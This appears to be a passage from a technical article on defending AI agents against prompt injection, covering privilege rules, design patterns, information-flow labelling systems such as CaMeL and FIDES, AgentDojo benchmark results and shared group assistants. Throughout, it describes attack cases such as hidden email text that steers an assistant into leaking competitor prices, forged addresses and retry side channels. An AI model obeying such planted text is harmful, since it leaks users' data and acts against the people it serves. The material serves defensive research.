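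One request, adapted from the design-patterns paper, shows how the rules differ. A customer has emailed the worker, who asks the assistant to reply with whatever the customer wants to know, using her recent mail. The email contains a visible request for a delivery date and a hidden request for the prices the company has offered a competitor.

If the assistant runs with the worker's permissions, it reads the email, searches her mailbox and puts both pieces of information in the reply. Every permission check passes because the mail server receives a valid token from someone who may read all these messages and write to this customer. The customer, who has no access to the worker's mailbox, has now searched it with her authority. The ACM Queue article describes this as an attacker giving the system instructions "using the victim's credentials". Access control does not keep the prices out of the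 draft, though the worker may notice them there.

If the assistant's privileges drop to the customer's, it loses access to the mailbox as soon as it reads the email. This blocks the attack's search for the competitor's prices, but it also blocks the legitimate search for the delivery date, because both need the same access. Searching first would not help, because the assistant doesn't know what to look for until it has read the email.

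The rule also needs interpretation before a program can enforce it. If the worker's manager writes to her, the assistant should not gain the manager's wider access, so "drop" has to mean keeping only the permissions that both people have. In a thread with ten senders, the assistant should keep only the permissions that all ten share with the worker. Forwarded messages and quoted web pages add authors whom nobody can identify. For ordinary email, the assistant will usually keep almost no permissions.

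*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a paper on injections that spread from agent to agent, proposes a version that doesn't need to identify the author. Once the model has been exposed to any untrusted content, the software that runs the agent marks the model's state as contaminated. The model can still do low-risk work such as summarising, classifying and extracting information, but the software blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. The model cannot lift this restriction itself, and the agent regains its full permissions only after its context has been erased or a procedure outside the model has approved the content.

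The worker can answer the customer by clearing the context. The assistant, which can access only the email, tells her that the customer wants a delivery date. She opens a new session and asks for the date in her own words. The assistant then searches with her permissions, and the customer's text can no longer influence the search. The messages it finds also come from other people, so it loses its privileges again once it reads them, but it can still show her the date. She types the date into the reply herself. The task takes two sessions and some manual work, and the attack succeeds only if she can be talked into asking for the competitor's prices.

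Each rule deals with a different attacker, and a developer can apply both. Capping the assistant at the worker's permissions stops her from reading colleagues' mail through it. Lowering the assistant's permissions once it has read untrusted text stops outsiders from using the worker's permissions through it.

### Deciding what the agent may do before it reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that preserve more of an agent's usefulness by restricting its actions in advance. The most complex one splits the work between a model that has tools and a model that reads untrusted text. That pattern belongs with the methods for tracking toxic data.

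In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions. If the user says "show me the latest message from Julia", the assistant chooses the command that opens it. The model never reads the results, so third-party text in them cannot inject instructions. However, the assistant can no longer summarise mail or answer questions about it, and the developer has to foresee every action that users will want.

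In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the worker asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A stranger who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient fixed in the plan. However, the assistant can no longer choose its next step based on what it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would rarely matter for an email assistant, as long as its plans can handle cases such as a list of recipients it doesn't know in advance.

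The plan fixes which tools run and in what order, but untrusted text can still influence their inputs. The stranger can rewrite the body of the email to the boss, who then receives toxic output from someone he trusts. For the customer's email, the plan would be to read the message, search the mailbox and draft a reply. This plan makes the task possible again, but the hidden text can influence the search terms, so the competitor's prices may end up in the draft.

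Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in CaMeL, a system that fixes the order of its tool calls from the user's request alone. In their smart home example, the owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An injection in the message substituted the attacker's ID. CaMeL followed its plan correctly and gave the attacker access.

The *code-then-execute* pattern replaces the list of steps with a program the model writes in advance. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to other models that have no tools. It can describe more complicated tasks than a simple plan but has the same weakness, since planted text can still change the contents of a message. If the program must keep database results away from every model, as in one of the paper's designs, the agent cannot check whether they answer the question.

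In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model with no access to harmful tools reads each document. Suppose the worker wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. One model per file answers only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice, and a final step collects the matching files and sends them. A malicious file can get itself wrongly classified, but it cannot affect how the assistant treats the other files or redirect the email. The pattern rules out free-text answers from the models that read the files and any task that requires comparing the documents directly. An attacker could still get a fake invoice sent to the accounts department, but a convincing fake would get through without any injection.

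The *context-minimisation* pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt, including text she has pasted from a website without noticing what it contains. For example, the system turns her request into a database query, then removes the request from the context before the model writes the answer. The answer can therefore reflect only the parts of her request that the query captured. The paper applies a stricter version to a medical chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor. The system deletes both the patient's words and the model's summary of them before it presents the diagnosis, so the reply cannot respond to anything the patient said.

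## How can a system track which outputs are toxic?

A system can track toxic output by labelling every item of data it handles and carrying the labels through each step. This technique, called information-flow control, is decades older than language models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposed a crude version, a single "contaminated" label for an agent's whole state. Labels that record who could have written each item and who may read it take more work, but they let the system permit some useful actions that the single label would block.

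### The lattice model

Most of these systems follow a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, in which some labels are stricter than others and any two have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data may move only to places whose label is at least as strict as its own, and a result computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels. In the simplest lattice, where data is either public or secret, a report that combines public and secret figures is secret, and the program cannot send it anywhere public.

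A system that runs agents has to keep secrets, and it also has to prevent untrusted data from gaining unauthorised influence over tool calls, stored memories and other changes of state, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes. Each item of data therefore needs two labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains them with the questions "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

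Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, show how to write both answers as sets of people. Let $A(x)$ be the possible authors of an item $x$, and $R(x)$ its permitted readers. When a model computes an output $o$ from inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, the labels combine as follows:

$$A(o) = A(x_1) \cup \dots \cup A(x_n)$$

$$R(o) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

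The system counts everyone who wrote part of the input as a possible author of the output, because any of them may have shaped it. Only people allowed to read all of the input can read the output, since the output may reveal any part of the input.

A program can now enforce containment with a check at each sink. Let $G$ be the trusted group, which contains the prompting user and possibly nobody else. If $A(o)$ includes anyone outside $G$, the output is toxic, and the system lets it into a sink only if both of these conditions hold:

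- everyone whose state the sink changes belongs to $G$;
- everyone who receives the output belongs to $R(o)$.

### Ana, Ben and Eve

Ana and Ben are colleagues and form a trusted group. Eve works elsewhere and has emailed Ana a proposal. Ana asks her assistant how the proposal fits with the project plan, a file that only she and Ben may read or edit. The assistant reads the plan and the email and produces an answer.

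| Item | Possible authors | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Ana | Anyone |
| The project plan | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Eve's email | Eve | Ana, Eve |
| The model's output | Ana, Ben, Eve | Ana |

The developer's own instructions are also in the context, but the example leaves them out because anyone who uses the assistant has to trust the developer anyway. Eve is outside the group, so the output is toxic. Three possible uses of it give different results:

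- *Showing Ana a summary.* Ana is a permitted reader, and the summary changes nothing that belongs to anyone outside the group. The system allows it, although Eve may have made the summary false.
- *Emailing Eve.* Eve is not a permitted reader, because the email could reveal the plan. It would also change the inbox of someone outside the group. The system refuses.
- *Editing a page that the whole company reads.* The edit affects people outside the group, and most of them may not read the plan or the email. The system refuses this too.

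The system refuses to send the summary to Ben unless someone makes an exception. As a member of the group, Ben has accepted the risk that the summary is false. But Eve wrote only to Ana, so Ben is not a permitted reader of her email.

If Ana asks only about the plan, the output's only possible authors are Ana and Ben, so it isn't toxic and the check does not apply. A developer may still want to enforce the condition on readers, in case the model publishes the plan by mistake. Costa and colleagues discuss both choices. Blocking leaks only when untrusted text could have influenced the action provides a form of "robust declassification", in which data can still reach people outside its permitted readers, but only in a trusted context, where the system assumes that the user intended this.

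The result also depends on where the first labels come from. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its address lines, and they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Errors about authors are more dangerous than errors about readers. If Ben has pasted a paragraph from a website into the plan, the file system still records Ben as the plan's author, and the assistant will treat a stranger's text as Ben's.

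### Two models and a controller

If the model that chooses the actions also reads Eve's email, everything it does afterwards is toxic. Willison proposed a way around this in 2023. In his dual-model pattern, a *privileged* model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them. If Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, the steps are as follows:

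1. The controller gives Ana's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it in a variable, VAR1. The privileged model sees only this name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
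5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the text to Ana.

The pattern treats whatever is in a variable as untrusted, without explicit labels, and the controller must never show it to the privileged model. That includes the summary, which Willison calls "potentially radioactive" because the email's instructions may have survived in it. He allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

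As with a fixed plan, Eve's text can still affect what goes into the tools. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the plan to the new address in Ben's latest message, and Eve has forged that message. The quarantined model extracts Eve's address, and the controller sends her the plan. Nothing in the pattern checks where the address came from. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

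The split also prevents the quarantined model from using any tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets this model call tools, but uses labels to limit which calls it can make after it has read untrusted data.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds labels to the dual-model pattern. Garby, Gordon and Sands describe how it works in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026). The privileged model writes a program to carry out the user's request, as in the code-then-execute pattern. An interpreter runs the program and stores any untrusted text in the program's variables. The quarantined model extracts whatever the program needs from that text.

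The interpreter labels each value with its source and carries the labels through the program. Before a sensitive tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and refuses the call if they violate it. The address in the forged message would be labeled as coming from an email, so a policy that required a trusted address would stop the assistant from sending the plan.

The labels also cover the program's decisions. Garby and colleagues give the example of an injected instruction to email an outsider if a customer's balance exceeds some threshold. The email doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL applies the condition's label to everything inside the conditional branch, so it treats the decision to send as secret and blocks the call.

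How much protection this gives depends on each tool's policy. In the smart-home test by Ji and colleagues, CaMeL gave an attacker access to the front door because a message had supplied the wrong ID. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have refused both the attacker and the daughter, whose ID was supposed to come from the same message.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES. Its planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, works one step at a time, so it can react to what it finds and doesn't need a complete program in advance. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise her latest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

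1. The planner reads Ana's request, which FIDES treats as trusted, and calls the mail tool.
2. The mail tool returns the emails with labels attached, and each field can have its own. If a field would make the label of the planner's context stricter, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner sees the variable's name in its place, alongside any fields that are safe to show.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the hidden text. The summary goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of everything that contributed to it.
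4. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name, taken from Ana's request, and the variable that holds the summary.
5. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels on the call and its arguments. If the call violates a policy, it doesn't run, and the planner learns this from the tool's reply and can try something else.

In the policies that Costa and colleagues describe, each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. One policy allows consequential actions only if no untrusted text has influenced them. Another allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients may read the data in it. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of the same tool. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, while allowing the text to come from an untrusted source.

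This suggestion prevents Eve from redirecting the summary, but it is not containment, because she can still falsify what the colleague reads. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could, for example, make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and they mention a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments as well. Containment would allow the message if the colleague belonged to Ana's trusted group and was a permitted reader, and refuse it otherwise. FIDES is stricter than containment in another respect, because its policy on consequential actions can stop the assistant from deleting Ana's own files after the planner has read Eve's email. Containment alone would allow the deletion.

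Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden text. If Ana wants a calendar entry for any meeting that an email proposes, the planner must first check whether the email proposes one. It queries the quarantined model, whose answer FIDES restricts to yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, another query puts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading.

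FIDES checks tool calls but treats the reply to the user as harmless. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks the labels for a whole plan before the plan runs, treats the screen as another sink and applies the same rules to each item it displays. This matters if someone besides the prompting user can see the screen.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs (*AgentDojo*, 2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 tasks for the agent, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. It also had goals for the attacker, such as having a security code sent to the attacker's address. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal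 in the same environment produced 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each test case, the attacker's text sits somewhere the agent will come across it, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a program inspects the state of the environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge, since an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

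- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal succeeds.

In June 2024, every model completed less than 66 per cent of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25 per cent of cases, and adding an injection detector lowered this to 8 per cent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

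Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary planner that puts every tool result straight into its context, and ran both with and without the label checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of injections that succeeded.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
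|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks with either planner. The main benefit of hiding text in variables was to preserve usefulness. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four environments, while the ordinary planner completed 42 per cent. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, this lead grew from 8 percentage points to 16. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1, up from 41 per cent, because o1 was better at using the variables.

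Some of the remaining failures were correct refusals. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker who plants an injection wants. A system that classifies text by its source cannot let the agent follow a file's instructions unless someone marks that file as trusted.

The zeros in the last column need some care. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks uses. A developer with a real mailbox has no such list. They also looked through the successes that AgentDojo reported and discounted those that only altered text, without changing the planner's course or leaking anything. A false meeting time in a summary would fall into this group. The zeros therefore show that the checks stopped the forbidden actions, but not that the agent's answers were true. (How these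 defences fare against attackers who adapt to them is a separate matter.)

Garby and colleagues report that enabling the policy checks halves CaMeL's task completion in AgentDojo's banking environment. The drop is similar to the ordinary planner's in the table, even though CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planning model.

### Gaps in the tracking

Labels protect only the flows that the system tracks. Garby and colleagues found two places where CaMeL fails to track a flow. One is a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change doesn't happen, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret. It treats the variable as public, even though the value "yes" reveals that the balance is high.

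The other gap is a loop outside the interpreter that tries again when a policy blocks the program. CaMeL doesn't track this loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can cause enough attempts can recover the whole secret.

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to guarantee only *explicit secrecy*, which means that it controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. They considered non-interference, a stronger guarantee that would cover such inferences, but found it too restrictive because once the agent had used a tool that reads secrets, it could use hardly any tool with publicly visible effects.

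Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language that should prevent such gaps. Every value carries a label, and every step of a computation passes the label on, including the steps that send text to a model and run the code the model writes. A program can also fork a conversation, let the model read something in the copy, and then discard the copy. Developers can therefore use ordinary commands to build the dual-model pattern or another form of isolation.

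A proof checked in the Lean proof assistant establishes a version of non-interference for every program in the language, and it also covers the interpreter that calls the model. Changing data that an observer is not allowed to see does not change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except that it may affect whether the program finishes. An agent written in the language completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The test result is strong but comes from one environment. The proof takes the developer's labels as given, and the system would not have detected the website paragraph in Ana's project plan.

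### Label creep

Suppose the assistant has read Eve's email directly into its context, and Ana then asks it to book a meeting room. The email is unrelated to the booking, but it is still an input to everything the model writes. The rules for combining labels therefore make the booking toxic, and the system refuses it because it affects colleagues outside the group. As the session goes on, new inputs can add possible authors and remove permitted readers, but they can't undo either change.

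This is label creep, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Eventually every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The problem is worse in language models than in ordinary programs, where an analyst can often see that one variable has no effect on another. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) explains that in a language model any input token can influence any output token. Label creep can keep a system from completing its tasks. With the label checks on, the ordinary planner in the table completed 20 per cent of Slack tasks, down from 93 per cent.

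Hidden variables prevent some of this, because text that the planner never reads cannot taint its context. They don't help when the planner has to read the text to decide what to do.

Constrained outputs help in some of those cases. FIDES can add an answer's type to its label, and it ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, through a choice from a list, to free text. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph, because one bit can hardly contain an instruction. But sometimes an attacker needs only one bit, as in David C's recruitment example, where the hidden line in the CV only has to turn a "no" into a "yes". Garby and colleagues add that nobody can tell from a particular run whether such an answer was a harmless exception or a leak. Costa and colleagues did not use constrained outputs in their AgentDojo tests,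 so the figures for FIDES don't measure how safe these outputs are.

Another approach is to work out which inputs the response needs. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for a subset of the context that produces a response about as good as the full context does. The system generates the response again from that subset alone, and the response gets only the subset's labels. In the meeting room example, it could leave out Eve's email and produce the same booking. According to the 2025 journal version, in over 85 per cent of cases in tests with an agent, the method assigned a more permissive label than a baseline that asks the model to predict the label. The new response cannot contain anything from the omitted text, but that text may still have affected which subset the system chose, so a small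 indirect influence remains possible.

Other researchers want to replace yes-or-no labels with measurements. *GIF* measures how strongly parts of the input affect the output, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. The second paper treats deciding which parts of a context to label separately as an unsolved problem. With measurements, somebody also has to decide how much influence from untrusted input is acceptable.

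*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) traces the influence of untrusted sources after the agent has finished. Its tool, NeuroTaint, goes through the log of everything the agent read and did. For each sensitive tool call, it searches the arguments for content from an untrusted source, first for exact matches and then for similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source. This catches cases such as a fake policy email that leads an agent to forward other messages, even though those messages contain none of the email's words.

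Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, 200 of which involved real influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. For comparison, they used FIDES as a detector that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, many of them due to label creep, where the agent had read something untrusted but made no use of it.

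The comparison is unfair to FIDES. The FIDES baseline reported nothing in 4 of the 20 agent frameworks tested, which suggests that the set-up may have been partly at fault. The system Costa and colleagues describe also labels the decision to call a tool, not only the arguments. If its planner had read the fake policy email, the system would have refused the forwarding without having to determine why the agent attempted it. NeuroTaint can explain an incident, but it examines the log too late to contain it. It also missed 13 cases, which a system using it as a gate would have let through.

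### Declassification and endorsement

People sometimes need to override even precise labels. Declassification lets more people read an item, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. Ana declassifies the summary of Eve's email when she decides that Ben may read it. To publish the summary on the company-wide page, she needs both, so she has to check and endorse the text and also decide that everyone may learn what the plan contains.

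A system should separate the decision to trust an output from the decision about who may read it, so that Ana doesn't publish a confidential plan merely by confirming that a summary is correct. The LLMbda calculus has an explicit command for endorsement, and Garby and colleagues proved that using it to change who counts as an author doesn't weaken the guarantee about who can read the data. Because the command appears in the program, a reviewer can find every exception by searching for it.

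Asking Ana each time would bring back the tiring approvals that labels could reduce. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could automatically endorse documents that pass an injection detector, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests relying on authenticated sources, such as signed documentation or code from a known maintainer. A signature proves who published a text, which is a better reason to endorse it than a harmless appearance, but it doesn't show what the publisher copied into the text.

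Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, automate declassification with a second model. They study an agent that holds someone's private records and deals with outsiders who try to obtain them through ordinary requests, not injected instructions. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a shared list that mixes true and invented facts about the person. When the agent deletes the invented ones, the outsider learns which are true, even though the agent has written nothing.

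Their defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It uses three levels of label, with outside recipients at the bottom, the agent's working memory in the middle and the protected records at the top. It permits a write of content $c$ to a destination $d$ if

$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathit{declassify}(c, d) = \text{SAFE}$$

Here $\ell$ is the label, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no stricter than". The *declassify* function is a separate model that receives only the relevant records and the proposed output, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. The owner of the records can also approve a recipient. Shim and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, where they say the model alone enforces the policy. But the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published for FIDES checks the policy in ordinary code before each call.

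With DeepSeek-V3.2, the list-tidying attack extracted 75.6 per cent of the sensitive items from an agent whose only defence was a carefully written prompt, but 2.3 per cent from one using FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9 per cent of the best prompt-based defence. FlowSeal needs the second model to complete harmless tasks. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that always answered BLOCKED, the agent completed none, because every recipient in the test was unapproved and the owners ignored requests for consent. FlowSeal is overcautious when consent is available. In a test where the owner would have agreed to share the records, it delivered 32.7 per cent of them, while four prompt-based defences delivered between 61 and 86 per cent.

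FlowSeal's proof covers everything except mistakes by the second model, and toxic output would be harder for that model to judge than the output in these tests. Shim and colleagues did not study prompt injection. If Eve has influenced the proposed output, the second model is reading text that she may have written for it, and such text often manipulated the judges that Gros and Gleave tested. A verdict of SAFE also determines only who may read the output, so FlowSeal could pass a false meeting time from Eve's email to the whole company.

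## What changes when a group shares one assistant?

When several people share one assistant, they all see output that only one of them prompted. Containment allows this if they form a trusted group. The developer supplies the group as a set $G$, and the program enforces it with the label checks described above. Somebody still has to decide who belongs in $G$ and what the assistant may read on the group's behalf.

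### Who belongs in a trusted group?

Each member of a trusted group should be able to find out who the others are, and people who leave should lose access promptly. Members also need similar access rights, because the assistant may use what it read for one member in a reply that another sees. Each member must also have agreed to be affected by output that other members' prompts produce, even when a stranger has steered it.

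| Group | Known and current membership | Similar access rights | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Yes, apart from visitors | Often not, since adults have work files and private mail | Doubtful, especially for children |
| Project team | Yes, if someone maintains the list | Mostly, for the project's own files | Yes, if the team asks each new member |
| Whole company | On paper, but it changes constantly | No | Rarely |
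| Public channel | No | Only for public material | No |

A household's members are known, but living together doesn't satisfy the other two conditions. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of single-user assistants that came to involve other people. Some of the studies looked at shared accounts, where users left sensitive details out of their prompts, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because they expected the others to look. Prompts about a disagreement could resurface when the people involved confronted each other. Parents inspected their children's histories and screened their prompts, and a child in that position has hardly consented.

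A project team comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because it is small and its members already work on the same files. A public channel meets none of them, so an assistant there should have access only to public material, start each question with an empty context and reply only to the person who asked.

Sharing one assistant across a whole company is risky, even though the existing directory and login system make it tempting. Colleagues have very different access rights. The head of personnel can open the salary file, for example, but an engineer can't. Colleagues can also have opposing interests, like an employee with a grievance and the manager it concerns. Most have never agreed to be affected by what thousands of others ask an assistant to read.

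Size is a problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose each member's assistant has a probability $p$ of being steered by a stranger's text in a given week, independently of the others. The probability that this happens to at least one assistant in a group of $n$ people is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, a number chosen only for illustration, the result is about 0.5 per cent for a team of 5 and 99.3 per cent for a company of 5,000. Real attacks aren't independent, because one attacker can email the whole staff, but a larger group still gives an attacker more ways in and more people to harm. A company can use its directory to log people in, but its trusted groups should be much smaller than the whole directory.

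### Three rules for what the assistant may read

Members of a project team rarely have identical access rights. A shared assistant can read with the rights of whoever is asking, only the rights all members share, or the rights of its own account.

In this invented example, Ana and Ben take on a third colleague, Carla, and the three share an assistant in a group chat. Ana can open 40 files, Ben 25 and Carla 10. All three can open 6 of these files. An administrator has given the assistant's own account access to 50 files. Later, a guest joins the chat and can open only 2 files, both among the 6. In the table, a file is "closed to someone" if at least one person in the chat can't open it.

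| Rule | Files the assistant may read | Closed to someone | After the guest joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker's rights | 40 for Ana, 25 for Ben, 10 for Carla | 34, 19 or 4 | 38, 23 or 8 closed to someone |
| Common rights | 6 | 0 | 2 readable, 0 closed to someone |
| The assistant's own account | 50 | At least 44 | 50 readable, at least 48 closed to someone |

If the assistant uses the asker's rights, Ana gets the fullest answers, because it can use everything she can open. But it posts those answers in the chat, so they can reveal any of the 34 files that Ben or Carla can't open. An attacker can also exploit her rights through text that other people add to the chat. If Ben has pasted a paragraph from a website, an instruction hidden in it could make the assistant quote one of those files when Ana asks a question. The rule works well if the assistant replies to Ana alone, in a session that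 contains nothing from the others.

An assistant limited to the group's common rights can reveal a file only to people who could already open it. Reader labels enforce the same rule for each item of data. However, limiting the assistant to common rights also means it withholds 34 files from Ana, 19 from Ben and 4 from Carla that they could open by hand. One member with few rights can therefore make the assistant nearly useless to everyone else.

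When the guest joins, the common set shrinks from 6 files to 2, but this affects only new searches. Earlier messages may already contain quotes from the other 4 files, and the files' contents may still be in the assistant's context. The developer also has to hide those messages from the guest and clear the context. Otherwise the guest can ask the assistant what the group discussed yesterday.

If the assistant uses its own account, it can draw on the same files whoever asks. Carla can open only 10 files but can ask about the 50 that the assistant can open, so she can learn about at least 40 that are closed to her. Giving the account access to a file therefore amounts to sharing it with everyone in the group, including people who join later. This is fine if someone picks the files with that in mind, as a team might when it sets up a project folder, but dangerous if an administrator grants broad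 access to save time, as with the service account that could open every mailbox.

A developer can also combine two of the rules by applying common rights to anything the assistant posts in the chat and the asker's rights to private replies in a separate session. Ana can then decide whether to copy a private answer into the chat.

None of the rules ensures that an answer is true. If the website paragraph is in one of the 6 common files, all three colleagues may read the same false answer. They accepted that risk when they formed the group, but the guest may not have.

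### Group assistants on the market

OpenAI's group chats let several people talk to ChatGPT in one conversation. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the assistant does not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat or create new memories from the chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of personal memory. If a group chat used the memory of whoever was asking, a question from Ana could bring details from her mailbox into a conversation that Ben reads.

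For memory, this design is closest to giving the assistant its own account, which starts empty. The account then fills with material from the group's conversation, which everyone in the chat can read, so the outcome is much the same as with common rights.

The design only partly meets the conditions for a trusted group. People join by accepting an invitation, everyone can see who is in the chat, and anyone can leave. However, Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that a chat could hold up to 20 people and that each of them could invite others with a link. Accepting an invitation shows that the newcomer agrees to join, but not that the other members agree to admit them. Members can remove most participants, but only after those participants have joined.

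OpenAI is withdrawing group chats from ChatGPT. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create a group chat or join one through a link since 9 July 2026. Existing chats remain available for now, but they are already read-only in the UK.

Of the two GitHub products discussed earlier, the MCP server follows the asker's-rights rule. The coding agent has the repository's access no matter who assigns the task, so it behaves like an assistant with its own account. That is sensible for a repository, where the collaborators can mostly read the same code already, but it would be a poor choice for an assistant that uses a whole company's files to answer questions.

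### Leaving access control to the model

A developer could avoid choosing a rule by giving the model all the files and telling it who may know what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, puts 26 models through three stress tests with simulated users:

- *Instruction following.* Users with different levels of authority make requests that may conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks for help continuing it. The model chooses which requests to accept and carries them out.
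- *Access control.* The model guards a secret, such as salary data, that only certain users may see. Others try to obtain it over several rounds by claiming false authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.
- *Meeting coordination.* The model has to find a time that suits all the required participants, some of whom reveal when they are free only if it asks them.

The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models. "Selection" measures whether the model accepted the right requests, and "execution" measures whether it carried them out correctly. "Privacy" measures how well the model kept the secret from unauthorised users, and "utility" measures how well it served authorised ones.

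| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

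Conflicts between users made almost every model less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution score fell from 94.2 when the requests were compatible to 86.8 when they conflicted. The models also differ in how they judge authority. In a separate test, the person with the most authority usually had a junior title, and the prompt explained that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than in a version where titles and authority agreed, while three other models were unaffected. A group that relies on the model to rank its members may therefore get a ranking it didn't choose.

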